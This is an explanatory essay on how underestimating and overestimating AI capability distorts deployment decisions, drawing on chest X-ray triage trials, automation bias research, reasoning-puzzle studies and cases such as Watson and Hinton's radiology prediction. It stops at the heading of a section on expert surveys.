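# How underestimating and overestimating AI distort deployment decisions in medicine, defence and infrastructure

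## Deployment decisions and the two ways of misjudging AI

Hospitals, armed forces and the operators of railways, power grids and computer networks now regularly decide how much of their work to give to artificial intelligence (AI). A deployment decision covers whether to use a system, for which tasks, with what authority and under what checks. It depends partly on an estimate of what the system can do, which can be too low or too high. *Capability denial* is the belief that an AI system cannot do a task when measurements show that it can. *Capability hype* is the belief that a system can do a task, or do it reliably, when measurements do not show this.

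### Clearing normal chest X-rays

British hospitals face such a decision over chest X-rays, which make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging. The UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* and ask whether software could report the normal X-rays by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. This would delegate the task to a machine, with no human checking the individual result. UK radiation rules currently forbid this by requiring a human to sign the final report. The company Oxipit already has software that does this, with the CE mark that a medical device needs for sale in the European Union.

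*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which a commercial product processed live cases without affecting anyone's care. Over 12 months at five National Health Service (NHS) hospital sites, it sorted 63,083 films and classified 12,422 of them as normal. Its sensitivity, the share of abnormal films it flagged, was 97%. Its specificity, the share of normal films it classified as normal, was only 35%. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses.

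Storey and colleagues divide those 31 by all the films and get a miss rate of 0.05%. A hospital considering letting the software work alone needs to divide by the 12,422 films that no radiologist would open, which gives a rate of about one in 400. Storey and colleagues suggest only moving these films down the queue. Radiologists also miss abnormalities. In a Danish study of another commercial tool, the software caught 99.8% of critically abnormal films, compared with 93.5% for the radiologists' reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

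A medical director who knew these results and still believed that no software can tell a normal chest film from an abnormal one would be in capability denial. One who concluded from them that software can take over chest radiology would have fallen for hype. A third director might accept every number and decide that one in 400 is too many, which is a judgement about acceptable risk and not an error about capability.

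### One task, one place, one date

Results for one product do not carry over to another. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies of software that sorts chest films unaided, with sensitivity ranging from 66.7% to 99.9%. The lowest figure comes from an Indian study of just over a million films, in which the software missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal ones. It still classified 99.9% of all films correctly because abnormal films were so rare. An enthusiast could accurately cite the overall accuracy and a sceptic the sensitivity, but sensitivity matters more because the software is meant to find abnormal films.

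A study by Vasilev's own group in Russia reported the highest sensitivity in the collection. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. That conclusion seems too strong for a hospital buying a different product, because only two of the 11 studies were prospective and the reviewers rated five as having a high risk of bias.

The task needs to be examined as carefully as the product. Nash and colleagues point out that radiology has no agreed definition of a "normal" chest film, and that researchers have defined it differently. Sorting images is also a different job from reporting on a patient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clean, and software that analyses only the X-ray can't take the patient's history and symptoms into account.

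Breast screening is a recent example of the same slippage. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE mark for software that closes clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. Constantin (2026) noted in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use. Citing that study as a measurement of the autonomous mode is a small version of the hype error, regardless of what other evidence the certifiers saw.

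The date of an assessment matters because products change. Leiden University Medical Centre began working with Oxipit in 2018 on fully automated chest X-ray reports. According to Oxipit, the two found this premature and moved to the narrower task of separating normal X-rays from abnormal ones. The hospital's doubts about automated reporting were reasonable, but it would have been a mistake to extend them to the narrower task. Those doubts are also weak evidence of what a report-writing system can do several years later.

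Scepticism about AI and enthusiasm for it can each be correct, and one expert may need both. At the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), two radiologists debated whether AI should read chest X-rays alone. Warren Gefter argued against, calling current models too inaccurate and unreliable for total autonomy. But he also said that AI identifies normal films well, as Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*. Saurabh Jha argued in favour, comparing the X-ray to a white blood cell count, which no pathologist re-verifies by hand. But for portable X-rays, he wanted the software to give a short summary of where the tubes and lines are, how well the lungs are aerated, and whether one has collapsed.

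In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. The two disagreed less than the poll suggests. Measurements from the time supported Gefter's position on full written reports. Eun Kyoung Hong, the radiologist who judged the debate, had compared four report-writing models and found unsupported statements at rates from 5% to 55%.

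A less careful radiologist could make both errors in one morning. After seeing a model describe a hip prosthesis on a chest film (one of Gefter's examples), the radiologist might decide that AI cannot be any good at spotting normal films, and then sign the same model's fluent drafts on routine follow-ups without reading them.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

A belief about what a machine can do has no effect until somebody acts on it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that is still a standard reference, Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Trust here means roughly the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands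 to lose something.

Trust in a system and reliance on it often differ. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) observes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A junior doctor on a night shift with no radiologist to call is in roughly that position.

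Over-reliance means accepting machine output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. Both terms describe single cases. A doctor who accepts everything from a very accurate tool will usually be right without showing any ability to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Raees and Papangelis think researchers should measure that ability. Telling good answers from bad takes verification, the effort a person puts into checking output before acting on it. How much checking is worthwhile depends on calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with the system's measured reliability on the task at hand. Lee and See add that well-placed trust is also specific, in that it differs between a system's functions and changes when conditions change.

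People misjudge AI in two ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, described people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001, *A Framework of Automation Use*). Automation bias leads to what Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call errors of omission and errors of commission. A doctor makes an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software didn't flag it, and an error of commission by ordering a biopsy of a harmless shadow because the software did.

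Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the person knows it is better than the alternative. Both tendencies can appear with a decision-support system, where software recommends and a person formally decides. Experiments with clinicians and military staffs have produced both.

Hype makes over-reliance more likely and denial makes under-reliance more likely, but beliefs about AI only loosely predict how much people rely on it. A radiologist can know a tool's error rate precisely and still accept its reading unchecked on the eightieth film of a shift.

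### Misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of this vocabulary goes back to a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman, of the Catholic University of America, and Victor Riley, of the engineering company Honeywell. They defined *use* as an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off, and named three kinds of failure. *Misuse* is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. *Disuse* is the neglect or underuse of automation. *Abuse* occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

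Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms to designers who overlook how rare the target condition is. In the British silent trial, 57% of the X-ray software's "abnormal" flags were correct, at hospitals where nearly half the films were abnormal. If the software had the same sensitivity and specificity in a screening programme where 5% of films are abnormal, then out of 1,000 films it would flag about 48 of the 50 abnormal ones and about 618 of the 950 normal ones. Only one flag in 14 would be correct. Staff who learned from this to ignore the flags would be acting reasonably, but they would sometimes ignore a correct one.

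Misuse and disuse are things operators do, while abuse is a deployment decision. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can cause the other two because it leaves people with whatever work the machine does not do. Denial and hype are beliefs that an operator, designer, buyer or minister may hold, and they are only one possible cause of misuse, disuse or abuse.

### Four outcomes

Each belief can do harm in two ways. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

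| Mistaken belief | Outcome | Example in chest X-ray reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | A useful system goes unused | A hospital ignores good results from its own silent trial, and patients wait weeks for reports |
| Denial | A capable system runs without safeguards | Managers regard the software as a mere sorting aid and set no audit, while ward doctors start to treat its "normal" as a finished report |
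| Hype | People hand over tasks without checks | A hospital lets software tested on outpatients clear post-operative films, and nobody re-reads a sample |
| Hype | An organisation removes people and training before the system can replace them | A department cuts its reporting posts on the strength of a sales presentation |

The second row is the least intuitive. People choose safeguards based on how capable they think a system is, so those who think it can do very little see no need for any. Underestimating AI can therefore have the same result as overestimating it, with a machine doing consequential work that no one monitors.

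The change in the last row is the hardest to reverse. Nash and colleagues warn that trainees need to see many normal films, because confidently calling a film normal is a skill that some consider harder than spotting disease. Experienced radiologists' thresholds may also drift if they see only abnormal films. Once radiologists stop reading the films the software clears, the hospital can no longer catch the software's mistakes by routinely comparing its reports with theirs. Nash and colleagues propose giving radiologists a random sample of the cleared films, which would preserve some of that check.

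### What people did and what they believed

Real cases are hard to sort into this table because accident reports and usage logs mostly record actions, and the same action can follow from different beliefs. A British hospital that does not let software clear X-rays alone may doubt the software or may simply be obeying the law. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the machine's usefulness as one cause of misuse and disuse, and failing to notice that there was a choice as another.

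A person's choice not to rely on a computer aid does not establish that they distrust it. In an experiment described by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked for a camouflaged soldier in some 200 photographs, then chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons based on their own answers or a computer aid's. Even among those who had just learned that the aid was far more accurate, 81% chose their own. Yet when asked to explain their choice in writing, only 23% of participants in one of the study's experiments said they trusted the aid less than themselves. The true share may be higher, since people do not always know or report their reasons.

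It therefore helps to separate documented beliefs from inferred ones. A belief is documented if the person stated it, preferably before the outcome was known, in an email, an order, a purchasing paper or testimony. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 2016. Weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, the company's president, Jon McNeill, wrote after a test drive, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". McNeill added that this was not a recommended use. The driver who died had ignored repeated alerts to keep hands on the wheel and probably overestimated the system too, but that belief is inferred from the driver's conduct.

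US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default mode for the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft the following year. The passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, which concerns ballistic missiles, justifies this on the grounds that operators have very little time to decide. An army could accept that argument while holding a fairly low opinion of the machine, so the guidance doesn't prove that the Army thought the machine's identifications were reliable.

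## How people misjudge what an AI system can do

Most people who make deployment decisions have not measured the system's abilities themselves. They infer them from sources such as a description of how the system works, a mistake they once saw, a high test score or an answer that sounded expert. Capability denial and capability hype both tend to start this way, and most of these inferences are partly true.

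### "It only predicts words"

The best-known argument for denying that an AI system can do a task concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to this argument, a model only predicts words, so it does not understand what it writes and therefore cannot do a task such as summarising a patient's notes or drafting a maintenance plan for a substation.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, so it is partly right to say that AI only predicts the next word. But the word "only" has been out of date since 2024, when companies began selling reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these further by rewarding them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Knowing what a developer rewarded also doesn't reveal what the model computes.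 For example, being able to add helps in predicting the last line of a long sum. Software that sorts chest X-rays predicts no words, so the description doesn't apply to it at all.

The inference that a system lacks understanding because it predicts words is philosophical, and its classic defence is older than language models. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules the person passes back answers so good that the questioners think a Chinese speaker is inside. The argument's narrow conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is that a program may make a computer appear to understand language without producing real understanding. Some critics reply that the understanding belongs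 to the whole system of person, rulebook and room, and philosophers still disagree about the argument.

A hospital doesn't need to settle that dispute, because Searle's story assumes that the room's answers are good. The room would pass any test of written Chinese that an employer could set. Searle was attacking the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls "strong AI". Even someone who accepts his whole argument needs separate evidence to conclude that a machine without understanding will fail at a particular task.

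### Parrots and moving goalposts

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the computational linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Much of the paper was about other risks of ever larger models, such as training data too vast to document. In lecture slides, Bender defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. Readers cannot tell from this definition how often such a system will be wrong.

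Bender has also made a stronger claim. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared using one to asking a Magic 8 ball. Bender may have meant that true answers are a by-product of word prediction, not its aim, which is arguable. But the remark is wrong as a forecast of performance, because guessing gets about a quarter of four-option questions right and current models do far better. Bender's slides for a talk to doctors are more careful. They set out criteria for appropriate uses of language models in medicine and test sample cases against them, which would make little sense if the models were right only by luck.

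The AI effect makes this kind of denial hard to correct. Once a machine can do something, people tend to stop treating that ability as a sign of intelligence. This happened with chess, speech recognition and image interpretation. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described the pattern in *Machines Who Think*, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that people call a system just computation once they understand it.

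It is sometimes sensible to stop treating a task as a test of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of positions and could do nothing else, so people rightly concluded that chess was poor evidence of general intelligence. But it is a mistake to treat "real intelligence" and "useful work" as the same thing. A manager who discounts every task AI can already do will always conclude that AI can do nothing useful.

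In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that self-interest is a main driver of AI hype. They quote Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said in 2018 that AI was urgent because people were dying in cars and hospitals. They answer that no miraculous improvement in road safety or health has followed. This is a better argument than the parrot comparison because it is about results. But the results would be just as disappointing if the tools worked and hospitals had not adopted them.

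Susskind accuses the doubters of "technological myopia", which means judging a technology's long-term potential by the limits of its current version. This differs from capability denial because a myopic doubter may still be right about the current version. Susskind also complains that he often hears people disparage ChatGPT and then learns, after a few questions, that they have never used it, which is closer to capability denial.

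### What Apple's puzzles measured

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a paper that many people took as proof that language models cannot reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on progressively harder versions of four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and ten need 1,023.

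The models did well on small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed as the stacks grew, at about eight disks for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Near that point they also produced less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method, so that they only had to carry it out, did not help.

The first well-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a three-person boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple's team had scored the models as failing those cases. Lawsen's objection is correct but doesn't explain every failure, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

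Lawsen also argued that the models were cutting long answers short by choice, and reported a small preliminary test in which several models wrote a working program for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because that program is a standard textbook exercise and the models' training data probably included many copies of it.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave the model only solvable versions of River Crossing. It got 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so that answer length was no longer an obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight disks.

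Then, in November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. They used fairly small models without special reasoning training. Each call to a model produced a single move, and the system accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of every alternative. If a model picks the right move with probability p, and only one wrong move competes with it, the vote picks the right move with probability

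1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

A model that is right 99% of the time should make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. If it instead answers each move repeatedly until one answer leads by four votes, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in 100 million, and a run of a million moves succeeds about 99% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so Meyerson and colleagues discarded malformed answers, which they took as a sign that the model had become confused. They also divided the task into steps themselves, so the result doesn't show whether a model can devise the plan.

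Apple's team had found a real weakness, and in mid-2025 an electricity company had good reason to hesitate before asking a single model to write out a 500-step switching sequence in one go. But the experiments did not rule out an AI system carrying out a long procedure, and one did so five months later. A buyer needs to test the whole system, including its checks, because it may be much more reliable than the model inside it.

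### Unfamiliar cases

Lack of understanding may predict which cases an AI system will fail on. This is a better argument for doubt than the claim that a system cannot do a task because it does not understand it. A system that has learned surface patterns should do well on cases that resemble its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. Its average score could hide this, because most test cases are familiar.

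An AI system's success at a task may depend on how common similar examples were in its training data. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. They suggest that its training data included few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because worked solutions are scarce on the web. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer example. OpenAI's GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. The cipher was the same in both cases, and the wording of the message would have made little difference to a person who understood it.

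Rare cases are often the ones that matter most in a hospital or a control room. A diagnostic tool may process thousands of ordinary pneumonia cases before an unusual infection appears, and a grid operator most needs help when several faults coincide in a way nobody has seen. The concern that a system may fail in such cases is a good reason to test it on rare and new cases, and to limit its authority until somebody has done so, but it does not justify assuming failure without a test.

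### Evidence that has expired

The prediction about unfamiliar cases has not always held. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checkable version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). A month earlier it had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Some 10,000 AI agents found that solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), though a mathematician disputes who deserves credit for the method.

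No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had published them. A computer-checked proof is also correct whether or not its author understood it, so it is an unusually clear counterexample to the idea that a system cannot do what it does not understand. Mathematics is a favourable case, however, because a failed proof uses computing time but harms nobody, and a program can tell success from failure. On a hospital ward, a failure can harm patients, and no program can check the result in the same way.

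Exam scores have become outdated just as quickly. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, selected because the models of the time got them wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 working with tools. A hospital board that based its view of AI on the first score could have reasoned soundly from good evidence, but if it still held that view 22 months later, it was in capability denial about questions of this kind.

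Guidance for buyers can also preserve old evidence. In *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, Coyne (2026) gives sensible advice, such as asking for independent evaluations and running their own tests before committing. Coyne also writes that machine learning has proved less effective at tasks that require nuanced judgement, but the two sources for that passage are from 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. This may be true of a particular product, but an article from 2018 cannot establish that.

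### Seeing an algorithm make a mistake

People can also give too much weight to one bad experience. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey demonstrated this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which gave the phenomenon its name. In most of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do. In others, they estimated how US states ranked by airline passenger numbers. A statistical model made these predictions more accurately on average.

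Before the main task, some participants saw the model's forecasts and then the correct answers. Others made their own forecasts and got the same feedback, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human forecasts. They lost confidence in the model after its mistakes, but barely changed their minds about human forecasters who made bigger ones.

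The soldier-spotting experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues had already shown that people preferred their own judgement to a better machine's. Dietvorst and colleagues added that this preference depends on experience, since people who had not seen the model err were fairly willing to use it. Consistent with this, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that people often gave advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm. So the public has no fixed dislike of algorithms. People may accept a system after a vendor's demonstration, then reject it after its first visible error in service.

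Participants may have reasoned that people learn from their mistakes and formulas don't. That is true of a fixed formula, but it doesn't justify choosing a forecaster who is worse now and has no time to improve. Others may have misjudged themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment with 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI advice. A doctor who underestimates their own error rate might therefore reject a tool's correct answers even if they know the tool's error rate exactly.

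### From one success to general ability

An exam score high enough to prove a denier wrong can also lead an enthusiast to overestimate an AI system. Phan and colleagues warned in their paper that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research on its own. Such a score is even weaker evidence that a model can manage a ward's discharge letters, where relevant facts may be missing and there is no answer key to check the letters against.

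IBM's Watson is the standard example of people reading too much into an impressive demonstration. Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then promoted it for cancer care. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project before cancelling it. The system had trouble extracting reliable information from patients' records, especially the timing of treatments. *AI Snake Oil*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes such purchases to a halo effect, in which people judge a technology by a few selected examples. This is plausible for Watson, but the purchase alone doesn't show what the hospital believed. Its managers may have known that the quiz proved little and hoped that the project would succeed anyway.

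Even a fair test can support a narrower claim than the one announced. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. When outside researchers let judges see whole documents and compared the software with expert translators, it no longer matched the human translations.

Fluent writing has a similar effect. Many users of ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist by rearranging what they typed, reportedly believed that it understood them. Modern models give much better answers, which makes their wrong ones harder to spot. In an experiment with 301 participants that Koch summarises, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) argues that AI experts also face pressures to interpret an opaque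 system by analogy with themselves.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured how far people generalise from a single success. They asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a particular question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

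For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. Seeing a correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, gave them little reason to change their minds about the system's ability at arithmetic. When people did generalise, they did so predictably enough for the researchers to train a small language model to imitate them. The model predicts that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). This fits Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people judge a machine harshly for its errors.

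A hypothetical example in the paper shows how this can make a stronger model give worse results. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is better by any ordinary test. A user tries both, correctly decides that the first is good only for arithmetic, and wrongly decides that the second can do all mathematics. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the user will get correct answers every time from the weaker model but only two-thirds of the time from the stronger one.

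To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. The score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who thinks a wrong answer is as bad as a missed right one has an α of 1 and would use the model whenever b is at least 50%. Someone asking about a drug dose might have an α of 99 and would then use the model only when b is at least 99%.

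GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but lowest at the 99% threshold (0.379), where a small model called Alpaca scored highest (0.392). GPT-4 was right more often, but people had more confidence in it when it was wrong.

The study is weak evidence that any current model is worse than a smaller one in high-stakes work, because the margin at the 99% threshold is only 0.013, the beliefs come from the imitation rather than directly from people using each model, and all eight models are from 2023 or earlier. The mechanism is more convincing than the ranking, so a hospital that upgrades to a stronger model should expect staff to try it on more tasks, including some nobody has tested.

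### Assuming that the product works

Vafa's participants had seen some of the model's answers, but many institutions have bought systems without any evidence that they worked. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) collects 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI or data-driven products failed and caused harm, and sorts them by type of failure.

| Type of failure | Example from Raji and colleagues |
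|---|---|
| The task is impossible | Researchers claimed that software could predict criminality from a photograph of a face |
| The engineering is bad | Idaho set disabled people's benefits with a formula whose makers had to discard two-thirds of their records |
| The system fails in use | Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in nearly half of their face-recognition searches in one year |
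| Somebody misdescribes the product | A start-up sold "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |

After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests for UK visa applicants, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Figures that high should have raised doubts about the method. According to the National Audit Office, the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results and had not yet asked an outside expert about the voice evidence when it began cancelling visas. Experts later gave estimates of the error rate ranging from 1% to 30%. Officials acted as if the system was reliable, but we can only infer whether they believed it was or simply wanted to look tough on cheating.

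Raji and colleagues find that critics of AI also often assume that it works, for example when they worry that a system is unfair or will manipulate voters. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype". Debating the ethics of using a system to predict crime makes little sense if it can't do so.

The 283 cases do not show how often AI fails, because the researchers selected only failures from a database of incidents and controversies. The paper dates from June 2022 and treats fears of convincing machine-written text as partly hype. Anyone who cites it for that point today is making the deniers' mistake of relying on outdated evidence. Its advice to check whether a product works before discussing anything else still applies.

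### Low AI literacy and the appeal of magic

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. People they surveyed had expected the opposite. The finding gives some support to the natural view that such mistakes come from ignorance and that education is the remedy.

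The less knowledgeable participants were more willing to use AI. The explanation that fitted was that people who know little about AI tend to see it as magical, and feel awe when it does something that seems to need human qualities. The pattern changed for tasks that do not seem to need those qualities. Differences in perceived capability did not explain the pattern, and neither did views about ethics or fears for humanity. Many of these people could therefore be eager to use a system without overestimating it.

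The paper's abstract suggests that explaining AI may reduce its appeal, and that an aura of magic could help companies win users. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that selling AI as magic may also lead consumers to overestimate the product. The research concerned consumers and may not hold for radiologists or air-defence officers. It does suggest that teaching staff how AI works could make them less willing to use it but leave any false beliefs about its capabilities uncorrected.

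### The advice to stop training radiologists

The most famous overestimate of AI in medicine came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who said at a conference in Toronto in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it obvious that the technology would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. This was advice rather than a deployment decision, since Hinton did not run a hospital or a training programme.

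Following the advice would have meant relying on AI to be ready on time. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify in diagnostic radiology, so halting training in 2016 would have started to reduce the supply of new radiologists around 2021, just when AI was expected to take over. If AI was not ready by then, a hospital system that restarted training in 2021 would have had to wait until about 2026 for its next radiologists.

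AI did not replace radiologists as soon as predicted, and demand for them grew. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training posts in 2025, and radiologists' average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Britain has a shortage of radiologists, as Nash and colleagues describe.

Hinton's 2016 remark was much more accurate about image analysis than about radiologists' work as a whole. Software now matches or beats radiologists at some narrow tasks, as the Danish chest X-ray comparison showed. But Mousa cites a study of Canadian hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also advise other doctors, supervise scans and carry out procedures. Faster reading can also raise demand, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner. In 2025 Hinton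 told the *New York Times* that his remark had been too broad, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Gong, Nugent and colleagues surveyed Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper in *Academic Radiology*. About one in six of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had ruled it out. Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues published a survey of 484 British medical students in 2020, in which 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology.

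Both surveys rely on questionnaire answers, and neither can separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else students had heard about AI. American programmes have continued to fill nearly all their training places, which suggests that other applicants replaced those who stayed away. The evidence supports the claim that expectations about AI discouraged some students, but it does not show that Hinton caused a shortage of radiologists. The harm would have been greater if the people who fund training posts had taken his advice, but in the United States they did the opposite.

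### Judging machines by a human pattern

Among people, abilities tend to go together. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, and a doctor who cannot recognise a broken leg is unlikely to be good at diagnosing rare diseases. Employers rely on this whenever they judge a candidate from a short interview. Machines' abilities do not follow this pattern. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

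Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists the belief that "easy things are easy and hard things are hard" among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to overconfident predictions. This belief can make people either underestimate or overestimate an AI system. A sceptic who sees a chatbot fail a children's puzzle may decide that it cannot help with a research problem, while an enthusiast who sees it solve the research problem may let it manage appointments unsupervised.

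Experiments suggest that people expect AI systems to resemble humans even when they don't. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. A study cited by Raji and colleagues found that policymakers often define AI by how human-like it is.

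*Human Learning about AI*, by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, reports that participants treated an AI's failures on tasks that people find easy, and its successes on tasks that people find hard, as especially revealing of its overall ability. This distorted their beliefs and could lead them to make bad choices about when to use it. In a field experiment with a chatbot that gave parenting advice, users lost more trust after unhelpful answers that didn't resemble what a person might have said than after equally unhelpful ones that did.

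## What expert surveys show about AI capability and trust

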